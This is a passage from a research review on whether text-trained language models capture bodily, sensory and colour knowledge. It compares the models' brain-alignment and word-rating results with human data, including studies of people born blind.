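More recent models predict activity even in regions that control movement. In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026) scanned seven people with fMRI as they talked with a partner about subjects such as their families and happy moments. The activations of Japanese versions of Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and GPT-OSS, with 8 to 21 billion parameters, predicted activity in auditory and sensorimotor regions, both when people spoke and when they listened.

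The match in the sensorimotor regions could partly reflect when and how much the person spoke, because speaking moves the mouth and the models received a second-by-second transcript of the person's speech. This weakens the match as evidence of bodily knowledge. Nakagi and colleagues also did not check which utterances the models predicted worst, so we can't tell from their study whether the physical gap in Llama-2 has closed.

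### Grammar and the language network

A model could learn a lot about feelings and objects without matching a brain region any better if that region makes little use of that knowledge. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) argue that the brain's language network is such a region. They studied eight Pythia models, which had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The developers of Pythia saved copies of the models throughout training, so researchers can compare each model with the brain at different stages.

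At 34 points in training, the researchers measured how well each model predicted the language network's responses in five sets of recordings. They compared this with the model's results on tests of formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules, which a model shows, for example, by preferring "the roses are red" to "the roses is red". Functional competence is the ability to use language to understand and deal with the world. The tests for it, which included Social IQa and PIQA, covered science facts, social situations and physical reasoning.

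The match with the brain barely changed over the first 128 million tokens, then rose steeply and peaked at 2 to 8 billion, less than 3% of the way through training. Formal competence levelled off at about the same time, but functional competence kept improving. In a different model, SmolLM2-360M, the average brain score rose only from 0.50 after 250 billion tokens to 0.54 after 4 trillion.

AlKhamissi and colleagues describe this as language models "outgrowing" the human language network. When they reduced every model to 128 units, the larger Pythia models did not predict the language network's responses better than the smaller ones did. Hong and colleagues, who tested models on electrode recordings, found that larger models did predict better.

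*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found a similar pattern in OLMo-2 7B, another model with copies saved during training. As the model trained, its representations came to predict activity on the left side of the brain, where most of the language network lies, better than activity on the right. This gap grew in step with the model's formal competence, and much less with its functional competence.

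Learning grammar may not have caused the match, because both studies compare curves over time, and early in training a model learns many things at once, including what common words mean. Three of the five sets of recordings are also the ones from the 2021 study. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics, and scores fell sharply when they fed the models random tokens of the same length.

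Training on Social IQa and PIQA improved the match in Zhou and colleagues' study, but growing skill at the same questions did not improve it in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues used MEG sensors that covered the whole head, while AlKhamissi and colleagues looked only at the language network. Reading about people and places also involves regions outside that network. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect functional competence to matter more in those regions, but say that current recordings are poorly suited to testing this.

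### Which meanings brains and models share

Researchers can also split a model's activations into kinds of information and test which kinds predict brain responses. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did this for GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*. They used sparse autoencoders to split each layer's activations into 16,000 to 32,000 features. GPT-4 sorted the features into groups such as meaning and grammar, and two people checked a sample. The researchers then predicted the fMRI responses of eight people who had listened to about six hours of stories.

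In GPT-2 XL's best layer, all the features together reached a correlation of 0.304 with brain activity. The meaning features alone reached 0.285, or 94% of that, compared with 0.127 for the grammar features. Random features with the same total variance as the meaning features reached 0.213.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues' emphasis on formal competence. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the brain match with test scores during training, while Guo and colleagues sorted the contents of finished models. The results could both hold if a model learns the meanings of words in context early in training, along with grammar, and those meanings account for most of the match.

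Guo and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of meaning predict responses in different parts of the brain. Before looking at their results, they used earlier brain studies to predict where each of five kinds of meaning should matter most. They tested 25 pairings of a kind of meaning with a brain region. Seven were significant, including six of the ten they had predicted. For example, features about concrete things best predicted responses in the back of the temporal lobe (at the side of the brain) and the nearby angular gyrus. Features about emotion best predicted responses in the front of the temporal lobe and part of the prefrontal cortex.

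However, Guo and colleagues report that removing the meaning features lowered the explained variance by 0.14, which is hard to reconcile with their total of only 0.092 for the full model. Their map of meanings is more persuasive than this removal experiment, though it too needs repeating with more people. *Back to the Feature* offers some support from electrodes on the brain's surface. It found that the sparse autoencoder features that predicted brain activity differed between temporal and frontal regions, and between the periods before and after a word began.

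In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) scored each content word in the Moth stories on 65 properties that people can readily interpret, such as colour, taste, body, social and fearful. They then used these scores and the activations of LLaMA2-7B to predict the brain activity of seven listeners, and measured the overlap much as Hadidi and colleagues had done with their baseline.

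Averaged across the brain, the model explained 0.039 of the variance, the 65 properties explained 0.028, and the two together explained 0.039. The variance that both could explain was therefore 0.028, or 71% of what the model explained. The properties explained only 0.0007 that the model did not. Some of the overlap may come from how fast the speaker was talking, because the researchers summed the scores of all the words heard during each scan.

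The ten most concrete properties, including face, body, colour and taste, shared more variance with the model than the ten most abstract. That seems to count against the idea that a model without a body misses bodily meaning. But nearly all the variance that the properties explained was shared with the model, so the difference may show only that concrete properties predict more brain activity than abstract ones.

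A bigger problem is that language models produced the property scores. The scores agree fairly well with human judgements, reaching 75% to 81% of the noise ceiling. But both the scores and LLaMA2-7B could lack any knowledge of taste or movement that text does not convey, and this comparison would not detect it.

### Training a model to predict brains badly

The evidence so far shows where models resemble brains, but not whether the resemblance helps the models. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried to remove the resemblance and see what else the models lost. They used BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with fMRI recordings of people reading *Harry Potter* or Moth stories.

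Merlin and Toneva trained each model to predict words while a second part of the network learned to predict the reader's brain activity from the model's activations. They reversed the training signal from this second part, so that training pushed the activations towards being useless for predicting the brain. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way but with the brain scans in scrambled order, so these copies had no real link between text and brain activity to unlearn.

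The researchers kept only the pairs of models in which the match with the brain had clearly dropped while word prediction had stayed about the same. They used probes to test the models on over 200 datasets covering grammar, word forms, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. Overall, the models trained to be worse at predicting brain responses scored lower than the comparison models. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama with both sets of brain recordings. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance for *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent for the Moth stories, where the training had reduced the match with the brain less.

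Merlin and Toneva conclude that likeness to the brain is important for linguistic competence. Their result may only mean that the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with the information the tests measure. The brain responds to grammar and meaning, so removing everything it responds to from a model also removes some information about grammar and meaning. One of the tests measures sentence length, which simple baselines can use to predict brain activity.

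The scrambled scans don't settle this, because they gave the comparison models no consistent signal to hide. A better comparison would make a model hide a different signal that also depends on grammar and meaning, such as how people rate the quality of a sentence, and check whether that model lost as much. The study also counts how often one model significantly beats the other, which is a poor measure of the size of the loss.

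The altered models still predicted words about as well as the comparison models, at least on the stories tested. This match was meant to make the comparison fair, but it also suggests that a model can lose much of its measured similarity to the brain without getting noticeably worse at the task it was built for.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict brain responses better. These models consistently beat the comparison models on the language tests, but they did not always beat the original models, which had none of this training, so it is unclear how much a model gains from becoming more brain-like.

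### Specialised models and specialised brain regions

An average over the whole brain can also hide changes in which regions a model matches. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, made versions of three models, each specialised in one of six areas: the senses, space, numbers, reasoning, social life and abstract concepts. They either fine-tuned a model on text about the area or told it in the prompt to focus on that area. They used a large database of earlier brain studies to identify the brain regions associated with each area.

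For each region, the researchers ranked the six specialists by how much better they predicted activity inside it than outside it. By chance, the matching specialist would have an average rank of 3.5. It ranked better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and brain dataset, and significantly better in 12. For example, when Llama-3-8B specialised through prompts, every matching specialist came first or second in the recordings of three people listening to stories.

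Prompts and training unrelated to these areas, such as making models experts in typewriter restoration or training them on pirate English, worked less well. Listing an area's vocabulary without any instruction also gave a weaker match in seven of nine comparisons, so the effect does not seem to come only from the words in the prompt.

The effects are small. Across all 62 participants, the matching specialist's correlation with activity in its region was about 0.001 higher than the others'. In the largest dataset, turning Llama into specialists barely changed its accuracy over the whole brain. This may be why Gao and colleagues saw no benefit from training models to follow instructions, since a gain in one region could offset a loss in another.

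Prompting worked about as well as fine-tuning, even though a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. The information that matched each region must therefore have been in the model already, and the prompt made it more prominent. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on practical questions, the training may likewise have brought out physical knowledge that the model had already picked up from text. If so, a poor match with the brain on physical sentences is not good evidence that the model lacks that knowledge.

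## Word ratings: how closely models match people on smell, touch and movement

Researchers can test more directly what a language model has learned about bodily experience by asking it to rate words on the same questions as people. Psychologists have collected people's ratings of thousands of words, such as how strongly they experience a rose by smelling it. Xu and colleagues compared four models with people on about 4,442 words. The models' ratings were close to people's on how pleasant or exciting a word is, but matched less closely on the senses and movement.

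The human ratings came from two public collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on dimensions that don't refer to a specific sense or movement, such as pleasantness, excitement, size, concreteness and how easy the thing is to imagine. Xu and colleagues used seven of these dimensions, which they call non-sensorimotor. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience things through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, the sensing of states inside the body, such as hunger.

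The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They received nearly the same instructions as the people, but the researchers asked them how strongly "human beings", rather than "you", experience something. They changed the wording because the model kept answering that it had no biological body. The people therefore rated their own experience, while the models estimated that of people in general.

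### Comparing a model with one person at a time

People disagree about these ratings, so no model could match everyone. Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's ratings resemble one person's as closely as another person's do. For each dimension, they correlated the ratings of pairs of people, then correlated each person's ratings with those from each run of a model. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model's ratings correlated less closely with people's ratings than people's ratings did with each other.

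| Dimensions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The amount of data doesn't explain the drop. The researchers had 22,730 pairs of people for each non-sensorimotor dimension but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each part of the body. Small shortfalls were therefore easiest to detect on the non-sensorimotor dimensions, where the models did best.

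This is a fairly low standard, because one person's ratings include quirks that a model can avoid by predicting the average. Suppose that any two people's ratings correlate at *r* and that their quirks are independent. A model that perfectly predicted the average of a very large group would then correlate with each person at √*r*, or about 0.71 if *r* is 0.5. A model that correlated only 0.71 with the average would correlate with each person at about 0.5 (0.71 × 0.71). It would match each person as well as another person does, yet miss half the variance in the average ratings. Every model except GPT-4 fell short of this standard on every sense and every part of the body.

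GPT-4 did much better. On touch, vision, and hand and arm movements, its ratings matched an individual person's slightly better, on average, than another person's did. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements, compared with 0.93 for pleasantness. The study's overall conclusion, that models fail to recover sensorimotor features, fits the other three models better than it fits GPT-4.

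Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare how models and people arrange words across several dimensions at once. For example, pasta and roses may both score high on smell, but pasta is closer to noodles when taste and appearance are included. For the OpenAI models, the correlation with individual people averaged about 0.4 on both the non-sensorimotor dimensions and the senses, and about 0.2 on movement. For the Google models, it averaged about 0.3 on the non-sensorimotor dimensions and less than 0.1 on both the senses and movement. The researchers did not compare these figures with the correlation between one person and another, so part of the drop for movement could arise because people agree less about it.

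### Images and the wording of the question

GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had trained on text alone. If images help, the newer models should have improved most on dimensions closely related to vision. Xu and colleagues measured this relationship by correlating people's ratings on each dimension with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and almost zero for taste. These correlations explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2.

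Training on images may not have caused the gains, because the models in each pair also differ in other ways, many of which the companies have not disclosed. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that reads only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) compared eight models on the same two collections and found that those trained on images were no better than the others at rating words for vision.

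Conde and colleagues also found that models matched people less well on the senses than on the Glasgow dimensions, but this may be partly due to the wording of the question. They kept the original question, which asks how strongly "you" experience something. People gave "lemon" an average of 4.45 for taste and GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but Google's Gemma-2-9B gave it 0.01. A model could give that rating if it answered for itself rather than as a person would, even if it knew a lot about lemons.

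*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models' ratings of how strongly words relate to each sense tended to be closer to the human pattern, though GPT-4o rated words too high for sound, touch and interoception (sensing the body's internal state).

Xu and colleagues mainly studied models from 2023 or earlier. *The Grounding Gap* asked 21 newer models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. An appendix gives a lower ceiling of about 0.78. If that figure is right, the best models have almost reached it.

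On the five sensory dimensions, ratings from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correlated with people's ratings at 0.87 and 0.88. Newer models have closed most of the sensory gap on this kind of question. Images don't seem necessary for this, since Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which reads only text, reached 0.81, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a related model that also takes images, reached 0.30.

The recent models were much worse at rating how strongly people relate a word to their own movement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.12. But Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, scored 0.69, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The larger models may be interpreting the question differently from people. The result is also based on a single question about movement, whereas the Lancaster Norms ask about five parts of the body.

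### How much bodily information text contains

A prompted rating may not reflect everything in the model's internal states. The model may also have seen the published human ratings during training. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, avoided both problems by testing static word vectors learned from Chinese web pages and news.

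They first collected ratings of 3,000 Mandarin words from 291 people, using the same 11 senses and parts of the body as the Lancaster Norms. They then trained a ridge regression to predict the ratings from the vectors and tested it on words it hadn't been trained on. The predicted and human ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. The predictions also preserved much of the geometry of the human ratings, with an RSA correlation of 0.54. Patterns in how people use words therefore contain a good deal of information about the senses and movement, which even a system much simpler than a modern language model can pick up.

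Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, ran a similar test on about 34,000 English words and phrases. On all 11 dimensions, their predictions were more accurate than using the average rating for every word. Their errors were smallest for taste and smell, whereas Chen and colleagues had found the weakest results there.

The disagreement probably comes from how the two studies scored their predictions. Most words have almost nothing to do with taste or smell, and in the Mandarin data over 80% of words scored below 1 on each. Gupta and colleagues measured average error, which would be small even for a system that predicted a rating near zero for every word. Chen and colleagues measured whether the predictions put words in the right order, which a system can easily get wrong when most of the ratings are almost the same. Neither result is good evidence that text conveys taste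 and smell especially well or especially badly.

### Knowing when asked and using it unprompted

A model that can rate a word's connection to feeling or the senses may not mention that connection unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* tested this by asking the same 21 models to list the first four properties or situations they associated with each of 293 abstract nouns.

Another language model sorted the answers into four categories. In the example given to the models, the properties for "sympathy" were a hug (sensorimotor), friends (social), joy (inner state) and the sun (verbal association). For each category, the researchers checked whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the model. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average correlation across the four categories, about 0.37, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.97.

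Models gave far more verbal associations than people did and mentioned inner states far less often. They gave about the same share of sensorimotor answers overall, but often for different words than people did.

"Longing" illustrates the difference. Mandarin speakers in Chen and colleagues' study gave it 4.15 out of 5 for interoception, by far its highest rating on any dimension. The regression on word vectors predicted 3.61, which was also its highest prediction for that word. The information that people feel longing inside the body is therefore available in text. Yet if the general pattern holds for this word, a model asked what comes to mind might list "distance", "absence", "poetry" and "horizon", where a person might mention missing someone or an ache in the chest. (These lists are invented.)

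Larger models were not reliably better at this task. Qwen3 8B reached 0.37, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.26 and GPT-OSS 120B reached 0.20. A second experiment used different words and categories and asked for five clues that would let someone else guess the word. The best model reached 0.36 on abstract words, against a human ceiling of 0.91.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. In the first experiment, people responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations. The ceiling estimates how well two groups of people would agree under the same conditions, so it doesn't account for differences in language or in who sorts the answers. But when people re-sorted the answers of three leading models, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01. The second experiment, which didn't have the translation problem, also found a large gap.

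The models matched people better on concrete words than on abstract ones, but their correlations for concrete words were still only 0.29 to 0.53, far below the ceiling of 0.92. These results don't fully support the paper's description of the gap as specific to abstract concepts.

On abstract words, the models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even when they came from different companies. The paper attributes this to training on next-word prediction, which rewards learning which words go together. But all the models had also been trained further to follow instructions, and the study didn't test them before that stage, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

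The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to look inside two Gemma 3 models and found features whose activity correlated with human ratings, at 0.6 to 0.8 for most dimensions. They measured these features on prompts that asked for properties of a word without naming any dimension, so some of the relevant information was active even when the models weren't asked for it.

Setting a feature to a high value made the model list more properties of the matching kind. The increase was 14.7 percentage points for a social feature, 9.4 for an inner-state feature and about 5 each for a sensory and a movement feature. This is evidence that the features can influence the model's answers, but not that the model normally uses them as people use feelings or sensations. Some features were broader than their labels, such as one that tracked movement but seemed to respond to forceful or momentous events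 in general.

### Sensory language in stories

A story gives a model more room to refer to bodily experience than a list of four properties does. In *The Zero Body Problem*, Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) compared stories that people and 19 models wrote from the same 1,000 prompts. They scored each story from its words' ratings in the Lancaster Norms and in a list of concreteness ratings, giving rarer words more weight.

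Every model differed significantly from people on at least 10 of the 12 measures of sensory language, though most of the differences were small. Google's Gemini models scored higher than people on most measures, and most of the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models scored lower. Given the same prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash opened with "The chipped ceramic mug warmed my hands", while Microsoft's Phi 4 opened with a narrator who has a knack for noticing peculiarities in everyday life. None of these models has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why some use more sensory language than people and others use less.

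The models that underuse sensory language may still represent it. Hicke and colleagues ran human-written stories through five small or older models and trained probes on the activations to predict each story's scores on measures of sensory language. The probes explained 30% to 60% of the variance in the scores for most senses and up to 85% for concreteness, but at most 17% for torso movements. Each score depends on which words are in the story, so the probes may partly be detecting the words themselves.

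The researchers suspect that training on human preferences discourages sensory language. In this training, developers show people pairs of chatbot replies and train the model to produce replies like the ones people prefer. In a public set of such pairs from Anthropic, the rejected replies used more sensory language on 8 of the 12 measures. The more typical a kind of language was of rejected replies, the more Llama models tended to underuse it in stories, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.92.

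This relationship was reversed for the Gemini models. The researchers also didn't know whether most of the models had trained on this dataset, and they didn't compare models before and after preference training. The explanation also would not easily account for the shortage of inner states in *The Grounding Gap*, because the preferred replies in Anthropic's data used more interoceptive language than the rejected ones.

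### Training models on human ratings

A modest amount of further training might be enough to bring out any relevant information that a model has learned from text but doesn't express in its ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words for the 11 Lancaster dimensions, then tested it on 1,572 other words.

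Training raised the model's RSA correlation with people from 0.19 to 0.72. On 7 of the 11 dimensions, its ratings then correlated with people's at above 0.8. For touch, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Taste improved less, from 0.36 to 0.56, perhaps because most of the training words had taste ratings near zero. The model's ratings for "shouter" were fairly flat before training, but afterwards they peaked at hearing and mouth movements, as people's do.

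The gains also carried over between languages. A copy of the model trained on Dutch ratings reached an RSA correlation of 0.58 on the English words. Those ratings covered only the senses, but the copy's match with people on movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

Wu and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 800 multiple-choice questions about things people see, hear, touch, taste and smell. This copy improved much less at rating words, and on 5 of the 11 dimensions it was no better than the original model. Practice with sensory facts was not enough to produce human-like ratings. The gains from training on ratings may be just as narrow. The researchers did not test whether that training makes a model mention bodily experience more often in lists or stories.

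The improvement on new words suggests that much of the original gap came from how the model turned what it had learned into ratings. The training data included no ratings for "shouter" or any other test word, so to rate those words well, the model had to use what it had already learned about them, mostly from text. It had also started low, with a slightly negative correlation for vision.

A model can therefore predict these ratings well without a body, though it still depends on people with bodies, who wrote most of its training text and supplied the ratings.

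The ratings also leave out most of what a body might contribute. A high smell rating means that people experience the thing strongly by smelling it, but does not indicate what it smells like. A rose and a rotting fish could receive the same rating, so a model could match every smell rating in the Lancaster Norms without representing any difference between the two smells.

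## Colour knowledge in blind people and in text-only models

People born blind learn about colour largely from what other people say and write, so they are the closest human comparison for a language model that learned colour words from text. The philosopher John Locke doubted that words could be enough, arguing that a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow while believing that "yellow" referred to their texture.

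### Animal shapes, skins and colours

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people of similar age and education. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile. They then correlated these shares between the two groups, much as in RSA.

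| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| One blind person with sighted group (average) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| One sighted person with sighted group (average) | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| How consistently sighted people described their piles | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The last row gives the chance that two words picked at random from sighted people's descriptions are the same. If people used ten words for an animal's pile, six of them "grey" and four "brown", the score would be (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 0.47.

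Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour, which was the easiest feature to describe, and most about their shape, which was the hardest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Knowing that a swan is a bird lets someone infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is white. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Most land mammals have fur, and half of the blind participants said that hippos do, while 30% said that elephants do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

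Touch may also explain part of the difference between shape and colour. Blind people can connect the word "round" to the feel of round things, but they have no such experience to connect with "white". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Another possibility is that people rarely mention the colours of animals. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis replied that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn typical animal colours (*Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals*, 2019). Neither explanation accounts for the furry hippos, though, so inference from kind probably plays some part.

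### Knowing a colour and knowing the reason for it

In 2021, Kim and colleagues distinguished knowing the colours of particular things from understanding why things have the colours they do. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes their three experiments with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. When asked for a common colour of bananas, only half of the blind participants said "yellow", compared with nearly all the sighted ones.

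The groups agreed much more about how likely two things of the same kind were to share a colour. Both expected two strawberries to match, and two stop signs, because a stop sign's colour helps it function. Both thought two books were less likely to match. A blind person could therefore be wrong about the colour of a banana and still know that two bananas are probably the same colour.

Participants might have remembered some of this from conversations about strawberries and stop signs. To rule that out, the researchers asked them to imagine an island with unfamiliar objects, such as green gems used for power and yellow devices for spraying chemicals in the home. Blind and sighted people again made similar judgements about which objects would have consistent colours, and they gave similar explanations. For objects whose colour serves a purpose, about half of each group's explanations referred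 to convention and about a quarter to making the object easier to see. In *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (National Eye Institute, 2021), Marina Bedny, the senior author of the study, said that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts.

Language can also carry associations that seem to depend on seeing. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many people born blind connect colours with adjectives much as sighted people do, for example red with "hot" and blue with "cold". *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also considered red heavier than yellow, but to a lesser extent than sighted people did.

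Blind people who know a thing's colour may not use that knowledge unless someone asks for it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Language models showed a similar pattern. They rated words' links to the senses well, but when they could choose which properties to list, they listed different ones from people.

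### Two stores of knowledge

If a sighted person and a blind person both know that roses are red, their brains may store that knowledge differently. One proposal is that the brain has two stores of knowledge, one derived from the senses and one from language. Sighted people would have colour knowledge in both stores, while people born blind would have it only in the one derived from language. Alfonso Caramazza, one of the researchers behind the proposal, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red through words, as others learn about quarks or justice.

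The main evidence comes from brain imaging. Wang, Men and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, studied how the brain represents colour knowledge in people who were born blind or lost their sight early. Lu, Wang and Bi (2023) summarise the findings in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*. Only sighted people represented the colours of objects in the posterior fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain, but both sighted and blind people represented them in the upper front part of the temporal lobe (the dorsal anterior temporal lobe). *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* interprets the temporal region as part of a store of knowledge derived from language.

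Reorganisation of the blind brain can't easily explain the second region, because sighted people use it too. The imaging shows that a person can have the colour knowledge found there without ever having seen colour, but it doesn't show that the knowledge comes from language. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that blind people infer much of what they know about the appearance of animals and objects from other things they know about them.

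According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *How Do Macaque Brains Represent Object Color Knowledge?* (2024), macaques also know the typical colours of objects, which supports the idea of a store that does not need language. In people, however, the two stores do not seem to be fully separate. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* examines whether colour knowledge in the visual cortex depends on its connection to language regions. According to Neuroscience News' *Color Knowledge Tied to Language-Visual Brain Circuitry*, the study compared 33 stroke patients with 35 other people. Stronger connections were associated with clearer representations of object colour in the visual cortex and better performance on colour tasks. Language may help to organise or retrieve what sighted people have learned by seeing.

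If the two-store proposal is right, a text-only model could at best have a counterpart to the language store. It would have the kind of colour knowledge that sighted and blind people share, but not the kind that only sighted people have.

### Colours and other sensations in language models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) provided early evidence that text conveys the arrangement of colours. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, they found that models' representations of colour words partly match how people perceive colours, with similar-looking colours closer together. They did not expect a complete match, because people use colour words for more than describing what they see, as in "red tape".

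In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of sensations were. The models received a written description of each sensation and three example ratings from people. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair and correlated the averages with human data. The table shows the best model for each kind of sensation.

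| Sensation | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The lower score for consonants probably reflects noise in the human data, since two halves of the human ratings correlated at only 0.46. The models also reproduced some known features of perception. For example, people hear notes an octave apart as especially similar, and the models' similarity ratings also rose at that interval. The researchers collected the pitch and consonant data themselves, so the models could not have memorised those ratings.

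The three highest scores were for sensations that people can describe with numbers on a physical scale. For colour, the models received hex codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. In one prompt, red was #FF0000 (255, 0, 0) and purple was #A020F0 (160, 32, 240). A system could roughly estimate how similar two colours are by comparing these numbers, without learning anything about roses or how red looks, so the high score for colour is weaker evidence than it seems.

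A second experiment is harder to explain with arithmetic. Marjieh and colleagues asked people and models to choose names for 330 colours in English or Russian. Russian speakers use separate basic words for darker blue (*sínij*) and lighter blue (*golubój*), and GPT-4 made the same distinction when it worked in Russian. Its most frequent choice was *sínij* for 18 of the colours and *golubój* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. The hex codes were the same in both languages, so the difference between GPT-4's English and Russian answers must come from how people use the words. This is evidence that human data, as well as the physical properties of colours, shapes a model's categories.

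GPT-4's colour names still differed from people's. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance-level agreement, its English names scored 0.59 against those of the people in the study, while names from a separate laboratory study of people scored 0.73. "Turquoise" was GPT-4's most common name for 46 colours, but people's most common name for only 15.

### Newer tests with finer shades

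Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, compared how models and people associate colours with concepts, a task that requires more than judging whether two colours are similar. Each group of about 50 students rated how strongly they associated five concepts with 71 colours, and the groups together covered 70 concepts, from "lemon" to "justice". The students saw coloured squares, while GPT-4 received hex codes.

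For each concept, the researchers correlated GPT-4's ratings with people's across the 71 colours. The average correlation was 0.71, or 0.73 when they averaged ten ratings from the model. Ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.93. GPT-4 did well on "love" and badly on "bird", so a lack of visible colour doesn't fully explain the gap. Its ratings were closest to people's for concepts that people strongly associated with a few particular colours. Once the researchers accounted for this, a concept's concreteness made no difference.

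Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that web pages let a model learn something like the connection between seeing a thing and reading about it. A page's code specifies colours as hex codes, often close to text about what the page shows, so a model can learn that certain codes often appear near "lemon". Sighted people chose most of those colours, so the codes also reflect what people have seen.

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did not significantly improve on the best text-only result when given a coloured square instead of a hex code. When it was given both, the average correlation rose to 0.80. The researchers also compared two Qwen-3 models with 4 billion parameters each. The text-only model averaged just under 0.4, and the version that takes images averaged 0.50. This comparison is fairer than one between versions of GPT-4 because the Qwen models are similar in size and design.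 But the second model also received a picture during the test, so training on images may not explain the whole gain.

Mukherjee and colleagues' results show that a model can learn a good deal about colour from text. They are poor evidence of a limit on how much it can learn, because frontier models are now much more capable than GPT-4 and these small Qwen models.

### Blind people and GPT-4 on the same task

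In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Having many colours would help only one object in each pair serve its purpose.

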